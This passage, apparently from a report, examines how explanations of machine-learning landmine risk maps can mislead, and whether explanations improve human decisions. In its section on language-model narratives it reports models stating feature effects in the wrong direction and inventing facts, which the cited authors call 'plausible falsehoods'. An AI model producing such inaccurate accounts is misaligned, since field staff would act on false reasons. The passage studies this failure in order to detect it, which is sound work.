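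To test the method, Li wrote a formula for an imaginary region, a 50-by-50 grid of points, so that the right answers were known. The formula had one effect of location alone, two features whose effects changed from place to place, one feature with a constant effect and one with a U-shaped effect. When Li applied GeoShapley directly to the formula, it recovered every part exactly. Li then added noise to the data, trained seven models and explained each one. In the table, "variation explained" is the share of the differences between points that a model could predict. The noise limits it to 97.5%.

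| Model | Variation explained | Effects recovered by GeoShapley |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 75.7% | Only constant, straight-line effects |
| Random forest | 90.6% | Some structure, with much noise |
| Multiscale GWR | 94.3% | Effects that vary by place, less accurately; not the U-shape |
| XGBoost | 96.4% | All, accurately |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian process, neural network | 96.9–97.1% | All, almost exactly |

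The GWR figure is for the data used to fit the model, because the software couldn't make predictions for new points. The comparison is also a little unfair because GWR assumes straight-line effects, so it couldn't fit the U-shape.

GWR would have a different problem with landmines, because it fits a separate regression for each place, and many of those regressions would have few or no contaminated cells to use. If 1.6% of cells are contaminated, a neighbourhood of 200 cells contains about three contaminated ones on average, and because contamination clusters, many neighbourhoods would contain none.

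The random forest result should worry people in mine action. The model predicted fairly well, but its explanation was noisy, because GeoShapley can only describe what a model has learned. A later simulation, *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025), also found that a random forest showed effects that vary by place less well than the best models did. Random forests are popular for predicting landmine risk. Saliba and colleagues used one in Lebanon, and in *Desk-AId* one did best among the simpler models tested for Afghanistan.

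Kiv (2026) checked whether the method still works when developers turn coordinates into more complex inputs. *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* compares eleven such encodings with plain coordinates on a small grid, on US counties and on the whole globe. Plain coordinates remained competitive throughout. At the global scale, the correlation between the recovered and true values of the harder-to-recover of two effects was 0.93 with plain coordinates and between 0.92 and 0.99 with the encodings. The size of the effect was harder to recover. In a global test with a more complicated formula, plain coordinates and most encodings recovered only 76 to 87% of the effect's true range. A map made this way would correctly show where an event matters more, but would understate how much more.

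Both tests used effects that change gradually from place to place, and Kiv smoothed the recovered effects before scoring them. Minefields often have sharp edges, such as a trench line or the bank of a canal, so the method may do worse on them.

A location effect also doesn't show what causes it. In Li's model of house prices around Seattle, location changed the predicted price by between −43% and +123%, more than any other feature. Li attributes this to employers, schools, transport and zoning rules, none of which were in the model. *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis* (2025) says the location effect captures influences that are hard to measure, such as local history. In a mine-affected district, "location +5" could reflect an old front line, or a survey organisation that happened to keep good records there. The team can't tell which, so a large location effect is best used as a prompt to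 find out what the data leave out.

Developers should first check whether they need coordinates at all. Mohammadi and Aslansefat's model of monthly crime in Hull, an English city, explained 89.52% of the variation with coordinates and 89.57% without them. Coordinates also help little in a district that was not in the training data, because the model has learned nothing about that location.

### Records show where people looked

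*Desk-AId* shows how records can change the meaning of a contribution. Its developers had the outlines of 12,098 hazardous areas in Afghanistan, but no land that anyone had confirmed as clear. They took two points from each outline as examples of hazard, then had to choose what to use as examples of safe land.

They tried picking random points anywhere in the country outside the recorded hazards. They also tried picking points 50, 500 or 5,000 metres from a recorded hazard, because they reasoned that surveyors were more likely to have looked there. Neither method guarantees that the points are on clear land. For example, a point 50 metres outside a badly drawn outline may be in the same minefield.

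The model trained on random points looked excellent at first, with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and the developers averaged it over hazardous and safe points, so guessing would score about 0.5. When *Desk-AId*'s developers tested the same model on safe points close to known hazards, F1 fell to between 0.49 and 0.57. In one part of Helmand province, the random safe points were 4 to 28 kilometres from the hazards. The model had apparently learned to tell parts of Afghanistan with recorded hazards from parts without, which is much easier than telling a minefield from the field next to it.

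The choice of safe points also changes what a contribution means. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 60% of hazard points are within a kilometre of a road. So are 10% of random points, and 55% of points 500 metres from a hazard. A simple model would multiply the odds of hazard by the ratio of these shares:

- with random safe points, 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, or +1.8 in log-odds
- with nearby safe points, 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 1.1, or +0.09 in log-odds

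The same road contributes a lot to the same cell's risk score in one model and almost nothing in the other, and both contributions are faithful to their models. With random safe points, the contribution compares the cell with all of Afghanistan, so it partly reflects that people live, travel and report accidents near roads. With nearby safe points, it compares the cell with land a short walk away. The first comparison may help a manager choose a district, while the second is closer to what a surveyor needs when drawing a boundary. *Desk-AId*'s developers got the best overall results by mixing both kinds of safe point, but each contribution then blends the two comparisons.

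The only published global importances are for the model trained on points 500 metres away. Five of the seven features in the smaller version of that model, including elevation and distance to roads, have importances between 0.154 and 0.158, so their order means very little. Population density is much lower, at 0.082, probably because the population data come in squares about a kilometre wide, so a hazard and a point 500 metres away often have the same value.

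Balanced training data cause another problem. Half of the training points were hazardous, so the contributions start from an average score of about 50%. In one of the two areas that the developers held out for testing, only 9% of points were contaminated. If the scores were otherwise accurate, a score of 0.9 would there mean odds of:

9 × (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 0.89

That is a chance of about 47%, not 90%. A percentage-point contribution from such a model explains a difference from an artificial average that does not exist anywhere in Afghanistan.

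The best remedy is to take both positive and negative training examples from land where survey and clearance are finished, as RELand's developers did, but such land exists only where teams have already worked. Another option is to add a feature for survey effort, such as the number of visits to each village, and then score every cell as if all had been surveyed equally. This partly separates the effect of reporting from that of the hazard. However, it requires records of visits that found nothing, which many programmes never kept, and it can't correct the scores for districts that nobody visited.

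Missing records can distort the explanation for a single map cell more than the global ranking of features. In a landslide study, *Uncertainties in landslide susceptibility prediction modeling*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2024) treated the landslide records of Xunwu County in China as complete, then deleted up to half of them, either at random or concentrated in the south of the county, and retrained their models. With half the records gone, the ranking of features in their random forest changed only slightly, but the weights of individual features in the same map cell could change drastically. Concentrated deletions also biased the predictions, especially in the south.

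The gaps in mine-action records are probably concentrated in certain areas, because whole districts were controlled by an armed group or too dangerous to visit. A mine action centre could copy the experiment by deleting one district's records at a time, retraining the model and checking which contributions stay about the same. If "recorded event" remains the top contribution in a cell after every deletion, a team leader can rely on it more. This only tests sensitivity to records that exist, so it may understate the effect of records that nobody made.

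### Cell size and neighbouring cells

Contributions also depend on the cell size the developers choose. In the earlier region of 10,000 cells, 160 were contaminated. Suppose the developers split each cell into four, and each hazardous area fits inside one of the quarters. Now 160 of 40,000 cells are contaminated, and the average falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. Contributions are measured from this average, so they change even though the mines haven't moved. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

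Small cells can also make poor data look precise. If someone records an accident 300 metres from where it happened, the recorded location will usually still be in the right 500-metre cell or a neighbouring one. On a map with 10-metre cells, like the one for Lebanon, it will be about 30 cells away, so the explanation may give a precise location in the wrong field.

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* studied a related problem in a network that takes maps as images and predicts coastal fog. The network's explanations depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the squares of the input maps, and relying on one grouping gave misleading results. The paper recommends comparing several groupings, since each tests a different aspect of the model. A risk-map team could do the same with cells of 250, 500 and 1,000 metres. A reason that appears at every size is less likely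 to be an artefact of the grid, though it could still come from a biased record. One that appears at only one size may be real but local, such as a single mined bridge.

Some models use neighbouring cells directly. *Desk-AId*'s most accurate network combined the features of each point with those of its five nearest neighbours. An explanation that listed only a point's own features would leave out its neighbours' contribution to the score.

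#### Maps of contributions

Analysts often map contributions, for instance by colouring each cell according to how much rainfall raised or lowered its score. Rainfall changes smoothly across a region, so its contributions usually do too, and readers can mistake the smooth pattern for a discovery about the land. Mohammadi and Aslansefat warn that unstable contributions can look like meaningful geography once mapped. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review in which about a fifth of the studies used explanation methods, adds that a plausible map does not show that the explanation is faithful, and warns against reading the map's associations as causes.

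Mohammadi and Aslansefat's own method shows how hard such maps are to judge. It moves some areas to other places on the map, keeps their other features the same and measures how the model's predictions change. In Hull, 16 of the 20 areas with the largest effects were in places that a local expert had marked in advance as informative about crime, and the top 20 hardly changed when the researchers added a neighbouring area to the data. However, over all 168 areas the ranking matched the expert's map only slightly better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where chance is 0.5), and adding coordinates had not improved the model's accuracy.

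The expert comparison also tests only whether the explanation is plausible. It can't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because an expert on crime in Hull doesn't know what a model with 500 decision trees does with a coordinate.

Maps may also show more detail than the calculation supports. For Seattle, the researchers divided 16,581 house sales into 100 groups, calculated one effect per group and coloured each sale by its group's effect. The colour of a single house therefore shows an estimate for a whole neighbourhood.

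Li deals with unstable maps by showing their uncertainty. For the Seattle data, Li repeatedly drew a new sample from the training data, retrained the model and recalculated the contributions. The final maps use grey for every house whose 95% interval included zero. On the map of how location changes the effect of a house's age, most houses turned grey. Mine action could use the same approach, but should resample whole districts instead of single cells, because neighbouring cells are so alike that treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Retraining a model hundreds of times is also slow, and resampling cannot reveal an error that every sample shares.

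#### Flattering tests

Testing a map model on randomly held-out data overstates its performance, and *Desk-AId*'s F1 of 0.9 came from such a test. Its developers trained the model on a random 75% of the data and tested it on the rest. Each hazardous area supplied two points. If the developers split the data point by point, as their description suggests, then for about three-quarters of the hazard points in the test, the training data included the other point from the same area.

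When the developers instead held out an entire area, the best model they report for it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, which is not far above chance, though it isn't directly comparable with the F1 score. Another model rated 71% of the same area as high or very high risk, which would be little help to a manager deciding where to send teams.

A test that overstates a model's accuracy also makes its explanations look more reliable than they are. Elevation, distance to the border and distance to the nearest river can together identify a spot almost as precisely as coordinates. A model can use them to recognise places near its training points. SHAP values would then correctly show that elevation raised the score, even though the pattern may not hold in a new district.

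Developers who hold out whole districts, as RELand's did with municipalities, should calculate contributions for the held-out cells too. If altitude raises the score in some versions of the model and lowers it in others, nobody should present its effect as a general rule. Reporting regions separately may help. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026), which models floods and landslides in Kerala and Nepal, calculates a separate feature ranking for each type of zone. Landmine cases are rare, however, so dividing them among zones leaves few in each.

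### When explanation methods disagree

LIME and Shapley values ranked the features differently in the worked example, and such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they came across it in their everyday work.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective, so developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This spares users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, for example if both count the same accident twice because it is in two columns.

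A better response would be to test which explanation is more faithful, but the design of the test can favour one method. The most common tests hide the features with large contributions and check whether the score changes as much as it should. In the worked example, LIME's weights came from hiding one feature at a time. A test that does the same would give LIME a perfect mark and the Shapley values a lower one, although both correctly describe the same model.

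The test can fail completely when features overlap. If two columns record the event and the test hides one, conditional filling-in recovers the event from the other and the score stays at 10.6%. The test would then suggest that the event doesn't matter. A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that tests based on removing features are severely limited as measures of faithfulness. It also advises checking how closely LIME's simple model matches the original near the case in question.

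The tests also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces some of this conflict to different definitions of faithfulness. Some researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's internal computation, while others require only that the score drops when the features it names are removed. Researchers who share a definition may still disagree about what should replace the removed values. On a map, this is again the choice of comparison group, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that users easily overlook this choice when a method has a built-in comparison value.

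Even so, recent tests give some idea of how much to expect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models with nearly equal accuracy, using one dataset on house prices in Californian districts and another on wines. The housing dataset is closer to a risk map because it covers places.

| | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
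| Faithfulness test failed | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank-based faithfulness (random contributions ≈ 0) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness depended far more on the dataset than on the method. SHAP and LIME were both reasonably faithful on the housing data and much less so on the wine data, so a good result on another dataset is weak evidence that either will be faithful on landmine data. A mine action centre has to test the methods on its own model.

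One way to test feature contributions is to copy Li's approach and invent a region where the rule for mine locations is known. Developers could take the real terrain, roads and records of a district, place imaginary minefields according to a formula, delete some of the reports and train the model as usual. If the contributions point to rainfall when the formula used only old camps and river crossings, staff will know not to trust them. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because armed groups didn't lay real mines by formula.

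A more direct check for a single cell is to rerun the model without the recorded event. The analyst deletes the event from a copy of the database and recalculates every feature that depends on it, so duplicate columns change together and the event features can't form impossible combinations. If the score hardly changes, something else is enough to keep it high without the event. This may be another accident nearby, in which case the team should look up both reports before it sets out.

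## What can an explanation show besides feature contributions?

Rerunning the model without a recorded event produces a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would alter the output. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) credits the idea to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) and notes that counterfactuals are not meant to explain a model's inner logic. This may not matter to a survey team, which mostly needs to know which fact to check.

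### Which record would change the decision?

*FACEGroup* (2024) gives a formal definition. For a cell with features x, the counterfactual x′ is:

x′ = arg min cost(x, x″), over all x″ in A(x) with f(x″) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the decision, such as "visit" or "don't visit", A(x) is the set of feasible changes, and the cost measures the size of a change. The counterfactual is the smallest feasible change that reverses the decision.

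The cell in the worked example has a recorded event, coca and grazing, and scores 10.6%. Suppose teams visit cells that score above 4%, the features are independent, and one cell in 20 has an event nearby (the earlier calculation assumed one in ten). By the same method as before, the cell would score about 1.1% without the event. If one cell in ten is near coca, it would score about 5.0% without coca. The cell would therefore come off the visiting list if the event were withdrawn as a false report, but not if the coca map were corrected, so the team should verify the accident report first.

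Sometimes no single correction is enough to lower the score. If the cell had two accident reports within 500 metres, withdrawing either one would leave the other, and the score would stay at 10.6%. Withdrawing both would lower it to 1.1%.

Counterfactuals can also show what would raise a score. A village whose cell scores 1.1% could learn that one recorded accident within 500 metres would raise it to 10.6%. This clearly shows villagers what information would make a difference, but anyone who wants a team sooner would also know what kind of accident to invent.

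Most of the counterfactuals that software could find on a risk map are useless. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, complain that existing methods often suggest changes nobody can make, such as changing one's race to get a job. The equivalent on a risk map is "this cell would score below the cut-off if it were 300 metres lower". Other changes are possible but pointless, such as building a road, which changes the score without removing any mines. A model made of decision trees may also switch its output at an altitude of 1,412 metres. The counterfactual for a cell at 1,415 metres would then be a drop of three metres, which only reflects where a tree happens to split.

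For mine action, the feasible set should contain only corrections to records that might be wrong, with the terrain held fixed. The penalty for each correction could reflect how reliable the record is, so that withdrawing a second-hand report carries a smaller penalty than withdrawing one whose position a surveyor measured. The counterfactual with the smallest penalty would then show the most likely error whose correction would change the decision.

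*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even a sensible counterfactual may stop holding as developers collect more data and retrain the model. For example, an official who has promised to visit a village if one more report comes in may find that the next version of the map requires two.

### Similar land that teams have already surveyed

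Experienced surveyors often reason from places they remember. Software can do something comparable by listing the surveyed cells that most resemble a new one, along with what teams found there, but it is difficult to define which cells count as similar.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, supply a usable measure, which they designed for environmental maps. They subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that metres and millimetres of rain become comparable. They then multiply each feature by its importance in the model, w, and calculate the ordinary straight-line distance between cells a and b:

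d(a, b) = √ Σⱼ (wⱼzₐⱼ − wⱼz_bⱼ)²

Here zₐⱼ is the scaled value of feature *j* in cell a. In the invented example below, the standard deviations are 400 metres for altitude and 4 kilometres for distance to an event.

| Cell | Altitude | Nearest recorded event | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 2,000 m | 1 km | Not surveyed |
| A | 1,800 m | 4 km | No mines |
| B | 1,200 m | 1 km | Mines |

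If both features count equally, A is 0.9 away from the new cell and B is 2.0 away, so the closest match is A, a clear field. If distance to an event counts three times as much as altitude, A is 2.3 away and B stays at 2.0, so the closest match is B, a minefield. Equally good models can give the same features quite different importance, so the choice of model can decide which precedent a team leader sees.

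One matching training point is rarely enough. *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a case where the nearest training point is an outlier and most of the points a little further away belong to a different class.

A handful of matches is also weak evidence when contamination is rare. In the earlier region, 11.5% of the flagged cells were contaminated. Five independent cells with that chance would all be clear about 54% of the time, so five clear matches shouldn't reassure anyone much. A single match with a notorious minefield could easily cause too much alarm. A count such as "Of the 40 surveyed cells most like this one, 5 had mines" is safer. The 40 cells should come from many different places, since five cells from one minefield amount to a single discovery.

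Similar cases are evidence about the land, but they usually don't show how the model reached its score. A neural network, for example, doesn't look up old cells when it scores a new one. If a cell scores high but hardly any similar cells had mines, an analyst should find out why before sending a team.

### Checking and qualifying the score

Calibration is the match between scores and outcomes. Developers check it on cells that the model did not train on. They group the cells by score and compare each group's average score with the share that proved contaminated. Suppose a group of 200 cells has an average score of 10%, and 12 of them turn out to contain mines. The observed rate is 6%, so the scores look too high. But with only 12 contaminated cells, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 10%, and the range is wider if some of the 12 belong to the same minefield.

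Developers can fix a consistent error by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed rates, but the curve may fail in a district with more or less contamination. A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every cell in the earlier region a score of 1.6% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide where to go.

Conformal prediction adds a statement of uncertainty to each prediction. As *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (2024) explains, developers train a model on one part of the data and measure its errors on another part, the calibration set. They then give each new prediction a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, say 90%. For a quantity, such as the hectares of mined land in a district, this produces a prediction interval. For a yes-or-no question, it produces a prediction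 set, which may contain "clear", "contaminated" or both.

The usual guarantee applies on average over all cells, so it is poorly suited to rare hazards. In the earlier region, giving every cell a set containing only "clear" would exceed a 90% target but miss every mine.

Developers can instead set a target for contaminated cells alone. Suppose the calibration data include 99 of these cells, and the tenth-lowest score among them is 0.02. If every cell scoring at least 0.02 has "contaminated" in its label set, a new contaminated cell has a 90% chance of getting that label. In the earlier region, about 16 of the 160 contaminated cells would still not get it, so a missing label does not justify releasing land.

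A set containing only "contaminated" is even easier to misread. Suppose developers also remove "clear" from cells that score above 0.06, because 90% of clear cells score lower. Then 984 clear cells and at most 160 contaminated cells would have a set containing only "contaminated", so most cells with that set have no mines. Field staff would almost certainly think that most of them do, and a plain rate such as "about one in nine" would serve them better.

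These guarantees also assume that new cells are like a random draw from the same population as the calibration cells. A new district breaks that assumption. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) gives more weight to calibration errors from nearby places, so the interval widens where the model has made large errors nearby. This works only if teams have already surveyed the neighbourhood.

### Marking land where the model should not be used

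Meyer and Pebesma designed their distance measure to find land that is too unlike the training data. They divide a cell's distance to its nearest training cell, dₖ, by the average distance between all pairs of training cells, d̄. The result is the dissimilarity index:

DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

With the weighted features in the example above, the new cell's nearest training cell is B, at a distance of 2.0. If A and B belong to a larger training set whose cells are 2.5 apart on average, the index is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. An index of zero would mean that some training cell had the same features as the new cell.

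To set the cut-off, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training cell using only cells outside its test group, the set of cells that developers hold out together when testing the model. The cut-off is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.15 and 0.33, values above 0.33 + 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.60 are outliers. The new cell's value of 0.8 therefore puts it outside what Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability. Cell B was the closest precedent available, but it was too different from the new cell for the model's test results to indicate how accurate the new cell's score is.

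To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks across Europe in which they knew the true values everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, errors matched the test results on average, and outside it they were much larger. In one task with values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. A common alternative, measuring how much the predictions of a random forest's trees differ, did not show where the errors were. Trees that had no training data from high mountains can still make similar predictions there.

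The method is better at excluding land from the area where the model applies than at estimating the error within that area. When Meyer and Pebesma used the index to estimate the error at each place inside the area, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. The quantity they simulated depended entirely on climate features in the data, so unfamiliar climates caused most of the errors, but a landmine model can be wrong for many other reasons.

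The edge of the area is partly a convention. An earlier version, *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020), set the cut-off at the 95th percentile, which gave 0.59 instead of 0.64 in the same task. Meyer and Pebesma also noted that replacing a feature with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could strongly affect the area.

The type of test matters more. With clustered training points, testing on random points gave a typical error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, while holding out whole clusters gave 0.036 and a much larger area. A supplier shouldn't report the lower error with the larger area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that chooses test groups so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between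 mapped locations and training points. For a map of plant species in South America, testing this way lowered the measured share of variation explained from 71% to 47%.

Schumacher and colleagues also count the training points within the cut-off distance, because the index treats one similar point the same as fifty. In their simulation with clustered data, the count explained 71% of the variation in error, compared with 40% for the index. In the western Amazon, the plant map had similar training points but very few of them. A mine action centre should count contaminated training cells separately, since 100 similar cells may include only one or two contaminated ones.

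On the risk map, an analyst can leave land uncoloured where the model does not apply and label it "model not applicable". Staff would then decide about that land from reports and interviews, as they would without a model. The uncoloured land also shows where new survey results would improve the model most.

The method can only compare features that are in the data. Another district with the same altitude, roads and rainfall will have a low index even if a different armed group fought there and mined schools instead of tracks. A mine action centre should therefore let people who know the history of the fighting exclude districts by hand.

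### Explanations written by language models

A large language model can turn a table of feature contributions into a paragraph in the team's own language. Researchers have tested such written explanations in credit, education, employment and energy, but the problems they found would also matter on a mine-action task sheet.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three largest SHAP contributions behind an unfavourable prediction, such as a refused loan, and asked them to explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Newer models exist, but among those tested the more expensive ones did best, so a programme can avoid many errors by not choosing the cheapest.

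In 86% of the mistakes about direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". Two models attributed past difficulties to students who had never failed a class, because none of the top three features supported the prediction of failure. GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts, telling employees with outside job offers that they had few.

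In the worked example, grazing lowers the cell's score by about 4 points. A language model asked to justify a high score might well write that grazing adds to the danger because herders cross the land. That explanation sounds sensible, and a team leader would have no reason to doubt it.

Software can catch many of these errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had a language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a narrative. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table and sent any errors back for rewriting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. When the researchers added a step to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

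That check doesn't cover invented causes. A sentence like "Fighters probably mined this field to protect the coca" can have the right rank, direction and value and still include a motive that no feature contribution can show. For a short task sheet, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers is safer because it leaves no room for invented causes. A language model could then translate the template once, and a person could check the translation.

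Fluent text may also make people less alert. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to an energy forecast so that its predictions became unreliable, then asked language models acting as readers to spot the unreliable ones. The models spotted 30% with the SHAP values alone and 15% when a well-written narrative was added. The size of the effect in people is unknown. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a warning about unfamiliar inputs separately, before the narrative. On a risk map, the area of applicability could supply that warning.

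*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 participants in which narratives made people follow a language model's predictions more often, including the wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw the case for and against an answer. A task sheet could do this with little effort by always including the strongest reason to doubt the score, such as an accident report with no named source.

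### Colours, cut-offs and layers

Most staff will see the map before they read any explanation, and many will see only the map. Studies of how people read such maps come mainly from weather, health and general cartography.

Karen Schloss and colleagues found in 2019 that people tend to expect darker colours to mean larger amounts, so a risk map on a light background should get darker as scores rise. Fading cells with uncertain scores is dangerous because a faded red looks like a low score. Alan MacEachren and colleagues reported in 2012 that people in their experiments found blurred symbols an intuitive sign of uncertainty, while colour saturation, which cartographers had often recommended, did poorly. Grey hatching is a reasonable choice for land outside the area of applicability, since it can't be confused with any colour on the scale.

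Green is a bad choice for low scores. Many people would take it to mean "safe", but in the earlier region one in 280 cells below the cut-off was contaminated. Colour-blind readers may also be unable to tell it from red.

In 2002, Cynthia Brewer and Linda Pickle compared ways of dividing health statistics into colour classes and found that putting an equal number of areas in each class was among the best for reading the maps. On a risk map with five colours, that would make 2,000 of the region's 10,000 cells the darkest red, though only 160 are contaminated. A better map would change colour at the scores where the programme changes what it does, and give the observed rates in the legend: "about 1 in 9 of these cells had mines" above the cut-off and "about 1 in 280" below it. Cells scoring just above and just below the cut-off will still look more different than they are, so users should be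 able to click on a cell and see its score.

People can mistake lines that show uncertainty on a map for the extent of the hazard. Hurricane forecasts often show a cone that widens because the storm's path is harder to predict further ahead. Lace Padilla and colleagues reported in 2017 that viewers tended to read the widening as the storm getting bigger. Similarly, a broad band drawn around a suspected minefield to show doubt about its position could make the minefield look bigger.

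Many mapping systems put uncertainty in a separate layer that users can switch off, so someone who exports only the risk layer for a presentation loses the warnings. The hatching that marks uncertainty should be part of the risk layer so that the two are always printed together. Before issuing a new map, a mine action centre could ask a few team leaders to point to land where the model shouldn't be used. If they point to the palest cells, the designers need to revise the map.

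## Do explanations improve decisions in controlled experiments?

A team leader can read a risk map and its explanation correctly and still decide no better than before. Researchers in other fields have tested whether explanations improve decisions by giving people a task and a model's advice, explaining the advice to only some of them, and comparing the results. None of the experiments in this section involved landmines, and most of the participants were members of the public.

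### Four different outcomes

Papers on explanations use "better" to mean at least four things. People may like an explanation, which researchers measure by asking people how helpful it was or how much they trust the model. They may understand the model, which researchers can test by asking them to predict its output. They may follow the model's advice more or less often. And they may make more accurate decisions. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

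Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy when measuring whether explanations help. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that explanations help, because more trust in a bad model does harm.

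*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people assessed claims with an AI's help. They rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but they reported using the explanations 48% of the time when the AI was wrong, not much less than the 56% when it was right.

Reliance and accuracy are even easier to confuse. In an invented example, people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right on 75 of them.

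| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (out of 75) | 63 | 69 |
| Followed wrong advice (out of 25) | 10 | 16 |
| Agreed with the model | 73 | 85 |
| Decided correctly | 78 | 78 |

The explanation raises the number of cases in which people agree with the advice from 73 to 85. They accept six more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. Under-reliance, the share of right advice that people reject, falls from 16% to 8%, while over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that they accept, rises from 40% to 64%.

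In general, if a model is right in a share *a* of cases:

change in accuracy = *a* × Δr − (1 − *a*) × Δw

Here Δr and Δw are the increases in the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. In the example, accuracy changes by 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 24 = 0 percentage points. With the same increases, accuracy would rise by 6.4 points if the model were right 95% of the time, and fall by 4.8 points if it were right 60% of the time. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, can therefore look like a success if researchers test it with a very accurate model.

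### What recent studies found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. The results are standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
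|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation vs no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation vs advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature contributions or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

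Advice with an explanation helped people a fair amount, but nearly all of the benefit came from the advice. Adding the explanation improved scores by 0.09 standard deviations, or about one more correct decision in 100 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The effect of the explanation was largest in the studies with the weakest methods, and in the most careful ones it could easily be zero. The differences between types of explanation, including the apparent advantage of feature contributions over counterfactuals in the table, were no larger than chance could produce.

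The effect was probably small in most of these tasks, although a small average can also result from large benefits in some tasks and harm in others. Sampling error could explain about half of the variation between results, and five unusual results accounted for most of the rest.

Several experiments from 2026 show the same pattern as the invented example. Marusich and colleagues tested language-model explanations and found that they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without improving average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions and made their timing less predictable.

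In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), online participants classified news articles with help from a GPT model. Detailed explanations were associated with about three times the odds of final agreement with the model. That estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.3 to 8.4), and the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial agreement with the model.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped people catch errors, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

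### Earlier warnings

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It tested whether people and AI together did better than whichever of them was better alone. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64. The shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them, which was not a significant difference.

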